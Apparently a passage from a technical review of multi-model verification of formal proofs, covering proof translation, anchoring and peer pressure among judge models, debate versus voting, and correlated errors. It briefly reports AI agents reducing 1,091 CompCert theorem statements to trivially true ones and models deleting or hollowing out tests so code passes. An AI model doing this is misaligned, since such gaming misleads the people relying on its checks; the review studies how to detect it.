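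The researchers tried this on three known bugs in Clang, a widely used C compiler, and each time the program stopped instead of returning a wrong value. All the versions in these tests were in C, so there is no direct evidence that a second language would have helped. The Go versions differed more from the original than the C versions did in which processor instructions they used. But many of the Go versions were nearly copies of each other, and after full optimisation the 73 Go versions produced only 21 distinct pieces of machine code, compared with 72 from the 97 C versions.

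### From one proof assistant to another

Rebuilding a proof in a second proof assistant guards against a bug in the first one's kernel, since a different kernel has to accept the new proof. It does not guard against a formal statement that misrepresents the original theorem if the translator works from that statement, because an accurate translation reproduces the error.

Translation between proof assistants is also difficult for models working without feedback. *ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each translation between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. The target system accepted 29.1% of the best model's translated statements, and the best result for full proofs was 10.5%. The main obstacle was the differences between the systems' libraries, as models did much better with proofs that defined everything they needed (29.7%) than with proofs taken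 from real libraries (5.2%).

The target system could accept a translated statement whose meaning had changed. Wu and colleagues took 322 statements that models had translated into Lean and Lean had accepted, and used a program to try to prove each one equivalent to a reference version. The program succeeded for 174, or 54%. The rest include statements whose meaning had changed and statements that were equivalent but that the program failed to prove so.

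The translator can work from several versions at once. In *MiniF2F in Rocq* (2025), models wrote Rocq statements of school-level problems using each problem's description in words and its existing Lean and Isabelle versions. The model may notice differences between these sources, but it may also copy a mistake from either formal version. The automatic check only confirmed that the result was a valid Rocq statement.

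Agents that can run the proof assistant and revise their work can handle much larger translations. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert and a group of agents translated CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The Rocq files for the part they translated contain 149,038 lines.

The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most proofs for later. The first audit found that they had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to `True`, which Lean can prove trivially, so every file had still compiled. If the agents had started on the proofs straight away, they would have "proved" all 1,091 without establishing anything about the compiler. Reviewing agents then compared the translated definitions and statements with the Rocq source in 11 broad rounds of review.

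Once the proofs were finished, the researchers used differential testing to compare the two compilers. After nine stages of compilation, their intermediate code was identical for all 18,807 programs compared at one optimisation level. The Lean versions of 202 functions from the formal development also gave the same results as the originals on 37.4 million inputs. This is strong evidence that the translation is faithful, but there is no machine-checked proof that the two developments are equivalent. The port also copies CompCert's definition of how C programs behave, so any mistake in that definition would be in both.

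## Passing work between the roles and settling disagreements

The critic, the adversary and the translator will sometimes disagree about an artefact. Anyone who sets up the four roles has to decide how much of the others' verdicts to show each model, and who or what settles a dispute.

### What each model sees of the others' verdicts

In a chain, each model receives the work and all earlier verdicts. In a blind parallel review, every checker reviews the same version in a fresh session without seeing the others' verdicts. In a relay, a person passes the work from one model to the next and chooses what to forward.

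A chain saves effort because the adversary can attack a version that no longer contains the faults the critic found. The adversary needs only the repaired version, not the critic's opinion of it. A person who relays the work can leave that opinion out, but a message such as "the critic was happy with this, please check again" reveals it.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured how much an earlier verdict affects a model's scoring. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. One version of the prompt presented the text as a revision with an earlier score below 4. The researchers had drawn that score at random, so it contained no information about the text. Seven of the eight models still gave lower scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points, and its acceptance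 rate fell by 22 percentage points.

The shift in scores was much smaller for code review, averaging 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other three kinds of task. This is encouraging for checks on programs, but it rests on five texts. In another test, on a company's classification data, showing an earlier wrong label blocked 48% of error corrections and flipped about 10% of correct judgements. Telling the model to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the shift, so it is safer to leave the score out.

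A shared message can also make a majority vote fail. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six small models judge whether content was safe after reading a message from six invented peers. When the peers abstained, the average model wrongly flagged 56.5% of harmless items, and a majority vote flagged 43%. When the peers all called the item unsafe, the average model flagged 87.5% of harmless items, and the majority vote flagged all of them. With individual error rates this high, a majority vote would fail almost every time even if the six models made errors independently.

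When peers disagreed with a model, it switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time if they said "unsafe", but to "safe" only 17% of the time if they said "safe". In a chain of such models, a false objection would spread more easily than a false approval. This asymmetry may be specific to safety judgements, where models tend to be cautious.

A model's early verdicts can influence its later ones even within one conversation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a model that assessed many review comments on the same scientific paper and carried its early judgements over to later comments. A critic that works through a ten-item checklist in one session might do the same, so it is worth checking each of the most important items in a separate session.

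### Reviewing blind, then reconciling

The following procedure combines blind review with a separate step for settling disputes.

**Inputs:** the original claim and its source, the artefact, instructions for each role, a maximum number of rounds, and a spending limit.

**Output:** "accepted" or "unresolved", with a record of every objection and how it ended.

1. Fix one version of the artefact. Give each checker a fresh session and only the material its role needs.
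2. Each checker answers "objection", "no objection" or "cannot tell". An objection must come with evidence, such as a quotation, a counterexample or an input on which two programs differ.
3. Merge duplicate objections, and remove the models' names and the number of models that raised each one.
4. Settle each objection. Run a test if one can decide the matter. Otherwise ask a judge model that has the original source. Send questions about what the claim's author meant to a person.
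5. Return the confirmed objections to the formaliser, and record why the others failed.
6. If the formaliser changes anything, repeat from step 1 with fresh sessions, and rerun every earlier test.
7. Accept when a full round leaves no objection confirmed or open. Stop with "unresolved" when the rounds or the money run out, or when a confirmed objection returns after two repairs.

Hamdi and colleagues used a similar design to label the causes of failure in their simulation code. Three models labeled each case separately, and any case on which they disagreed went to a fourth. The fourth model received the original evidence and the three sets of reasons, without the models' names, and was told not to count votes or defer to any of them. It could also add a label that all three had missed. However, it only saw cases in which the three disagreed, so it could not catch an error when all three gave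 the same wrong answer.

### Debate compared with voting

The best-known alternative to blind review is *debate*, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually for two or more rounds, and then a vote picks the final answer. Using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Du and colleagues reported gains over a single model in arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. Later researchers have mostly studied whether discussion improves results beyond voting alone.

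Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), explain why debate among similar models can go wrong. In their theory, a model first infers a reading of the question, θ, and then answers according to it. After the model has seen answers *z*₁ to *z*ₙ from the others, the weight it gives to each reading is proportional to

(weight before the debate) × P(*z*₁ | θ) × … × P(*z*ₙ | θ).

Suppose a model initially gives the right reading four times the weight of a wrong one. Five other models then each give an answer that is twice as likely under the wrong reading. Together, their answers multiply the odds in favour of the wrong reading by 2⁵ = 32, so it now has eight times the weight of the right one. This calculation counts the five answers as independent evidence, even if all five models learnt the same mistake from the same data.

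Estornell and Liu prove that as more copies of one model join a debate, the chance that a round changes the leading interpretation falls towards zero. They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more of the models share a misconception. The proofs assume that the question and the other answers affect a model's response only through the interpretation it infers from them.

In one set of experiments, models repeated an answer more often when more of the 11 answers they read agreed on it. Despite this tendency, debate among six copies of GPT-3.5 raised accuracy on arithmetic from 53% to 88%. Accuracy reached 93% when the researchers kept only varied and relevant answers and had a model correct errors in those answers before passing them on. Without these steps, replacing three of the six copies with Mistral, a weaker model, lowered accuracy from 88% to 56%. The main results do not compare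 debate with a plain vote, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from discussion.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with a plain vote, using five copies of a model. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a single Qwen2.5-7B model scored 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a plain vote 76.9%. For Llama 3.1-8B the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Voting also took less computation, since it needed no further rounds. Debate did better on some individual benchmarks.

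Their explanation is that debate, on average, leaves a model's confidence in the right answer unchanged. In their theory, a model holds a weight for each possible answer and adds one to that weight for every peer that gives the answer. With weights of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, the model gives the right answer with probability 3/5. If five peers have the same weights, three are expected to be right and two wrong, so the expected weights become 6 and 4 and the probability is still 3/5. A particular debate can still raise or lower the model's confidence.

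This argument assumes that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. A counterexample that anyone can check should be more persuasive than a mistaken objection, and Choi and colleagues did improve debate by giving correct answers more influence. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts their result with another 2025 theory, in which debate can beat a vote under certain conditions.

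*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports the largest comparison at equal compute. For each of 23 small models, it compares a three-round debate among three copies to a vote over nine separate answers.

| Benchmark | One model | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
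| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the difference on common-sense questions was statistically significant. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because each model's input included the others' answers. Debates between three different models also did one percentage point worse than votes among the same three.

During the discussion, models changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange, so a second or third is rarely worth running. *HCP-MAD* (2026), which describes another debate system, reports that in late rounds models sometimes just swapped answers or stayed deadlocked.

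Debate can still beat voting when both use the same number of model calls. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o inferred product attributes that a listing did not state. With ten calls for each method, debate was right 87.9% of the time and voting 86.7%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found a slight average advantage for debate, though many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

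These experiments mostly used questions with one short answer. Reviewers of a proof instead return lists of faults, and a fault that only one reviewer noticed may be real.

### How many objections should stop the work

Suppose four checkers each object wrongly to a sound artefact one time in ten, and each notice a faulty one six times in ten. If their verdicts are independent, the rule for combining them has these effects:

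| Objections needed to stop the work | Sound work stopped | Faulty work let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 87.0% |

The first row comes from 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344 and 0.4⁴ = 0.026. Requiring two objections seems like a good compromise only if all four checkers look for the same faults. In the voting example, only the adversary flagged that the checkers might not be independent, so a rule requiring two objections would have discarded that objection.

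When the roles differ, it makes more sense to let a single confirmed objection stop the work. If confirmation removes four out of five false objections, each checker's false alarm rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the four together stop 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8% of sound work. The share of faulty work let through stays at 2.6% if confirmation never dismisses a real fault, which is optimistic for a judge model but reasonable for a good test.

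Real verdicts are rarely independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judging models. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set if their errors were independent. With four checkers whose errors overlap in this way, the first rule in the table would stop less than 34% of sound work but let through more than 2.6% of faulty work.

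*Theoria* (2026) reports results for three automatic methods of certifying answers to difficult exam questions. When all three had to approve, they certified 36.2% of the answers, and 97.0% of those were right. When two approvals were enough, they certified 58.9%, of which 93.6% were right, and when one was enough, they certified 75.7%, of which 89.3% were right. But each method alone could certify 56.8% of the answers and be right about 91% to 93% of them, so requiring two approvals was hardly better than using the best single method.

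### A vote, a judge, a person or a test

A test is usually the best way to settle a dispute, because its result doesn't depend on how well either side argues. The test still needs protection from the models. Miranda (2026), in *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research*, warns that models sometimes write tests that check nothing, or delete tests so that the code passes. In his own projects, three models review each change separately, the model that wrote it corrects it until they approve, and people make the final decision. He gives no measurements of how well this works.

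A judge model can rule on objections that no test covers, but there is little evidence about how well it does so. In TriAdReview, the system by Zhou and colleagues, judges ruled on 212 suggestions that the writing model had rejected. They upheld the rejection in 58.0% of cases, ordered a compromise in 26.9% and sided with the reviewer in 15.1%, but nobody checked whether these rulings were correct.

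Zhou and colleagues describe the judge as a third party, but under their published rules, DeepSeek judges one reviewer's rejected suggestions even though it wrote the document and rejected them itself. The full system cost seven times as much as the writing model alone. It added a second reviewer, the judges and a second round together, so we cannot tell from its higher score how much the judges contributed.

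A judge should be a different model from those on either side, partly because judges tend to favour models similar to themselves. It should also be allowed to leave a question open. For nine disputed answers, *Theoria* let four judges choose either side or call the problem ambiguous, and required three votes for a verdict. Hiding which answer came from the official key made little difference, though nine cases is a very small sample.

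A person is slower, but can decide what a claim was supposed to mean. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a person settled 174 disagreements between two judging models, siding with Gemini 2.5 Flash in 56.9% of them and with the much smaller phi4-mini in the rest. Automatically trusting the larger model would therefore have settled many disputes wrongly.

The person also checked a sample of the 698 items on which the two models agreed, and accepted their verdict in 89.1% of the sample. If the sample was typical, the person would have rejected about 76 of the 698 shared verdicts. Someone who reviews only the disputes would miss all of these, so checking some of the agreed verdicts is worthwhile too.

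### Repeated checks on a limited budget

Another option is to discard a doubtful artefact and generate a new one. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), have *n* identical checkers vote separately on each output, and generate another if fewer than *k* approve. Let *b* be the share of bad outputs, *c* the cost of one check relative to generating one output, and *P*(good) and *P*(bad) the chances that a good or bad output gets enough approvals. Then

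share accepted, *A* = *b* × *P*(bad) + (1 − *b*) × *P*(good)

failure rate = *b* × *P*(bad) / *A*

cost per accepted output = (1 + *nc*) / *A*.

In one test, a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. GPT-4o-mini gave in or made some other error 62% of the time. A single check approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones, and cost 29% as much as producing an answer. With six checkers, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer.

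Watts and Sokol say they required four approvals out of six. But their formula gives a failure rate of 15.4% if three approvals are enough and 3.7% if four are needed, so the experiment probably used three. If so, requiring a fourth approval would cut failures by about three quarters and raise the cost from about 6.5 to 8.8 times that of an unchecked answer.

They also project failure rates as low as one in a trillion. This projection holds only if checkers approve at least one good output more often than every bad one, and a sample of 100 answers cannot rule out a rare mistake that most checkers find convincing. If such a mistake exists, extra checks by the same model would make it more common among the accepted answers.

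Running the checks one after another saves money, because the system can stop once the result is certain. With the four checkers in the table above and a rule that one objection is enough, a faulty artefact needs 1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ ≈ 1.6 checks on average instead of four. The checkers still must not see each other's verdicts. However, the formaliser receives only one objection at a time, so it may need more rounds of repair.

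### Loops that end in approval

A loop that continues until a reviewer approves gives a faulty artefact many chances to pass. If the reviewer wrongly approves it 10% of the time and the fault is never repaired, the chance of approval within five independent rounds is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%, even though the reviewer's standards have not changed. The procedure above therefore keeps a confirmed objection open until a test or a judge shows that the fault is gone.

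Giving solutions a second chance to pass validation can inflate published results. *Critic-Guided Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reasoning for Reliable Mathematical Problem Solving* (Sharif and Rehman, 2026) reports accuracy gains of up to 13% from a two-round loop. The paper seems to have counted a solution as correct if the validating model passed it in either round, so the second round would have raised the figure even if the solutions were no better.

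Rising scores are similarly hard to interpret when the reviewer that guides the revisions also gives the scores. In *CAF-Gen* (2026), which describes a system for mapping arguments, a model reviewer's acceptance rate rose from 34.6% to 91.3% over the revision loop. The final versions were reportedly better, but some of the reviewer's objections were debatable or too strict. In *HLER* (2026), a reviewing model's average score for economics papers rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10. Clarity improved by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3, so much of the gain was in presentation.

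*LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated repeated submission to model reviewers. The reviewers had accepted every model-written paper after two cycles of revision, but had still not accepted 5% of the human-written papers after five cycles. This suggests that repeated review and revision may favour text that suits the reviewers, though it does not show that the accepted papers were worse.

A fixed number of rounds at least limits the amount of computation. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) found that quality stopped improving after about three rounds and set its limit there. Other systems stop when the text stops changing. *AstroReview* (2025), on telescope proposals, treats a revision as insubstantial if its similarity to the previous draft exceeds 0.90, and also checks whether the score has risen by less than one point. It needs the similarity check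 because the writing model sometimes made only superficial edits while the reviewer repeated its comments. Neither check is enough for a formal proof, because a draft can stop changing while it still contains a serious error.

Long loops can also fail because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a discussion grows with every round. Ferreira and colleagues found that some of their models had no room left to answer and returned nothing, which the scoring program counted as wrong. When seven copies of one model debated, at least 93% of final answers on three benchmarks were empty. Debate seemed to trail voting by 1.8 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 points after the researchers raised the limit.

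An easy way to test the approvals in a review loop is to take a version that the reviewer rejected early on for a confirmed fault and resubmit it several times in fresh sessions. If the reviewer often accepts it, its approval of the final version is weak evidence that the fault is gone.

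## Why different models miss the same errors

Another checker is useful only if it catches errors that the earlier ones missed. In the 1980s, software engineers used basic probability to explain why separately written programs fail on the same inputs, and their argument applies equally to models that review proofs.

### Uneven difficulty

Some errors are harder to notice than others. Let θ(*x*) be the share of checkers that would miss error *x*. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) bases its theory on the corresponding quantity for programs, the share of independently written versions that fail on a given input.

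Choose two checkers at random and keep each from seeing the other's work. For a particular error *x*, each misses it with probability θ(*x*), so both miss it with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the errors gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E is the average over errors and Var is the variance. The term (E[θ])² is the shared miss rate predicted from the average miss rate alone, assuming independence. Variance is never negative, so two checkers chosen this way share more misses than independence would predict, unless every error is equally hard.

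Suppose each checker has a 10% chance of missing each error in the easy half and a 50% chance of missing each error in the hard half. The average miss rate is 30%, so if misses were independent across all errors, two checkers would both miss 9% of them. They actually both miss (0.1² + 0.5²)/2 = 13%, and the extra four percentage points are the variance in miss rate across errors. If one checker has missed an error, the other has a 0.13/0.30, or 43%, chance of missing it too, because the error is more likely to be a hard one.

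Nobody in this example copied anyone or learnt from the same source, so the fact that two models miss the same errors is not enough to show that they have the same training data. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment also made the same mistakes while working separately.

The argument assumes that only the item links the two checkers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this assumption using Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at unfamiliar quantities. Small models answered each question several times. After the researchers subtracted the average error for each question and run, the correlation between two answers from the same model was between −0.010 and 0.032. Almost all the dependence came from the question and the prompt.

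Uneven difficulty also affects majority votes. If three checkers each miss a particular error with probability θ, a majority misses it with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. For θ = 0.7 this is 0.78, so the vote is worse than a single checker on any error that most checkers miss. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave a condition under which a majority vote among several versions of a program is still better than one version. A rule that lets one confirmed objection stop the work is never more likely to miss an error than a single checker, since all three checkers miss it with probability θ³, which is at most θ.

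The theory is hard to use for predicting how well a particular pair of checkers will do. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, point out that it describes the average over randomly chosen pairs, and a given pair may do better or worse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual because the variance is difficult to estimate. The variance also depends on which errors occur. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that a program's reliability can differ considerably between users because they give it different inputs. Similarly, two models that rarely miss the same faults in textbook proofs could often miss the same ones in research papers.

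### Methods with different weaknesses

So far, all the checkers have found the same errors difficult. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), where teams can use different methods. If method A misses error *x* with probability θ_A(*x*) and method B with probability θ_B(*x*), then

P(both miss) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

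The covariance replaces the variance, and unlike a variance it can be negative. It is negative when the errors that are hard for one method to catch tend to be easy for the other. Two checkers can then miss fewer of the same errors than they would if their misses were independent.

The invented figures below illustrate the formal case for separate roles. In them, a critic is good at finding mismatches between a claim and its formal version, an adversary is good at finding unstated assumptions, and the two kinds of error are equally common.

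| Kind of error | Critic misses | Adversary misses | Two critics both miss | Critic and adversary both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the claim | 10% | 50% | 1% | 5% |
| Unstated assumption | 50% | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 13% | 5% |

The critic and the adversary have the same average miss rate, but together they miss 5% of the errors, compared with 13% for two critics. The figure would be 9% if misses were independent.

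More generally, a mixed pair misses no more errors than the average of an A-only pair and a B-only pair, because 2*ab* is never greater than *a*² + *b*². It can still do worse than two copies of the better method. For example, if the adversary missed 60% of both kinds of error, it and the critic would together miss 18%, and a second critic would be the better choice.

The theorem does not establish whether the covariance is negative for real models. Giving two models different instructions changes what they check for, but if neither has learned that a certain theorem requires a finite set, both will miss the error of applying it to an infinite one.

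### Errors that defeat every checker

A few errors of that kind can remove most of the benefit of adding checkers. Suppose four checkers each miss 20% of the errors. If their misses were independent, all four would miss only 0.2⁴ = 0.16%. Now suppose that a tenth of the errors defeat everyone, and each checker independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20%, but all four miss

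0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁴ = 10.01%.

That is more than 60 times the figure under independence, and no number of further checkers would bring it below 10%.

Looking only at pairs of checkers cannot show how serious the problem is. Suppose, for example, that each error has difficulty θ = *u*⁴, where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. Most errors are easy, a few are very hard, and none is certain to be missed. The chance that *n* checkers all miss an error is 1/(4*n* + 1).

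| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of errors defeat everyone | All miss, if difficulty varies gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% | 2.4% |

The last two columns have the same values for one checker and for two, and the correlation between two checkers' misses is 0.44 in both. Yet a third checker is nearly useless in one case and still worth adding in the other. The only way to tell which case applies is to count how often all the checkers miss the same error.

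In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) did this with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. Chen then used the correlations between pairs of models to predict how often this should happen, and got about 2%. The calculation relied on a standard statistical model in which difficulty varies gradually. Its predictions were accurate for randomly chosen pairs of models, but the gap between the predicted and actual rates widened as the groups grew, as it does between the last two columns above.

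Chen explains the gap with the same kind of formula as in the example. If a share π of the questions defeats every model, and each model independently fails on a share *α* of the rest, then all *m* models fail on

π + (1 − π) × *α*^*m*.

As *m* increases, this falls towards π but never below it.

The evidence for such a floor is still limited. Chen is the preprint's only author and works for a company. The 5.2% is based on 17 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A smaller test also suggests a floor, since all 18 models failed on 5 of 63 difficult programming problems.

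Any method that picks one of the models' answers, such as a vote, fails when every model is wrong. On MATH-500, the best single model got 83.6% of the questions right, and picking a correct answer whenever at least one model had it would have raised that to 94.8%. In practice it was hard to get any of that gain. On another set of questions, Chen tried several ways of predicting which of 15 models would be right, and none did noticeably better than always using the best model.

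A review can avoid this limit because it does not have to choose among finished answers. A critic's objection may lead the formaliser to write something that no model had proposed, and a proof assistant can reject every version.

Chen also compared votes by different models with votes by one model. Across all 455 groups of three from the 15 models, a majority vote on a hard set of multiple-choice questions was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because weaker models outvoted it. Voting worked better among models of similar accuracy. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the best single model, and a vote by three of them was on average 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three answers from that model.

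### Giving the same wrong answer

Most studies compare models in pairs, which helps in deciding which model should check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

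When two models both answered a question incorrectly on HELM, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each HELM question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

This measure shows how similar two models' mistakes are on the questions both get wrong. Unlike error correlation, it doesn't show how often both are wrong on the same question. Two models could fail on mostly different questions and still give the same wrong answer to the few they both miss.

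More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong. This rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average, while sharing a company adds only about two points. But on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added five points, while sharing a company added 6.6 and sharing a base architecture added 7.6.

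Models from different companies are not always different models. On the HELM benchmark, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

### A measure that allows for chance

Simple agreement makes accurate models look alike. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will have the same result on 82%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce:

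κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A value of 1 means the models always agree, 0 means they agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

The observed agreement uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. If the two models give option *o* the probabilities *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*), their agreement on that question is the sum of *p*₁(*o*) × *p*₂(*o*) over all the options. This avoids treating two nearly identical models as opposites because one is 51% sure of an answer and the other 49%. The expected agreement is

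*a*₁ × *a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. The first product covers agreement on right answers, and the rest covers agreement on wrong ones.

For example, two models that are fully confident in every answer and right 80% of the time on four-option questions have an expected agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they actually give the same answer to 75% of the questions, κ is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

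Goel and colleagues used this measure to test whether judging models favour models that resemble them. They took 8,707 questions that made sense with or without answer options. Thirty-nine models answered both versions, and nine judges decided, without an answer key, whether the answers to the version without options were right. The researchers calculated each judge's similarity to each model from the multiple-choice version.

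Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because good models tend to resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

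The judges also favoured similar models from other families, so a critic from another family may be lenient towards the formaliser if the two tend to make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had no way to make a model less similar without changing its ability, so they could not show that similarity caused the higher scores. Their judges were also fairly small models from 2024.

Kim and colleagues show how such a bias can arise without any preference for a familiar style. They used one model as the judge, marking other models' answers against its own. When another model made the same mistake as the judge, its answer was marked correct. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge.

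In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with accuracy even between models from different developers. If that continues, replacing an old critic and an old formaliser with better ones will reduce errors, but the remaining errors will be more likely to get past both.

### Forecasts and rough estimates

Forecasts and estimates are a useful comparison with multiple-choice tests because they don't have a short list of wrong answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

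Spiro concludes that three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. The previous section's formula for equivalent votes gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2.

However, the measure itself produces much of this correlation, because each model's error is the difference between its forecast and the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and make unrelated guesses around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half of the questions turn out "yes". The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of guesses has a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. This is higher than the correlation Spiro found, even though the two forecasters share no misconception.

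Correlating the forecasts separately for questions that turned out "yes" and "no" would be more informative. Spiro does report one sign of a common bias that this problem cannot explain. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

The study of Fermi estimates avoids the problem of shared outcomes because it measures how far, and in which direction, each estimate is from the true quantity. Across 105 pairs of models, the average correlation between their errors was 0.83. A few questions about extremely large or small quantities inflated this figure, and methods less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67. The models therefore tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. The models were small, but unlike the forecasting result, this correlation is hard to attribute to the way error was measured.

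### Where shared errors come from

Models share some errors because some questions are hard for nearly all of them. But difficulty alone does not explain why models choose the same wrong answer, or why better models do so more often. Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models rose only slightly on harder questions, too little to explain why it increases with accuracy.

Models also learn from much of the same writing. Spiro found some evidence that they pick up mistakes people had already made in print. Before ChatGPT existed, forecasters on Metaculus overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by about 25 percentage points, and the models later did the same. Across five subjects, the correlation between human and model biases was 0.87, though five points are too few to be sure.

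Similar training methods may add to this. Most developers train their models to follow instructions, and similarity increased more strongly with accuracy in models trained this way. Architecture seems to matter less. The Hugging Face figures show more agreement between models with the same base architecture, but such models may also share training data or descend from the same trained model. Goel and colleagues looked at models with an unusual architecture called Mamba and concluded that a new architecture may not be enough to make errors more varied.

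Choosing a critic from another model family removes only some of the shared errors. In Chen's comparison of 15 models on a mixture of tests, the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On a harder one, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them. In the study of Fermi estimates, errors were not detectably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models.

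Some shared errors come from how the roles are set up, such as when every model works from one model's misreading of the source. This cause is the easiest to remove, by giving at least one checker the original source.

### Wrong answer keys and multiple choice

Much of this evidence depends on an answer key, and a wrong key makes good models look as if they share a mistake. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test. Two models each answer 90% of questions correctly, and their real errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. In 1,000 questions, both will give the true answer to about 40 of the 50 with wrong keys, and these will count as shared errors. In total, both models will be marked wrong on about 56 questions, and they will have given the same answer to 78% of them.

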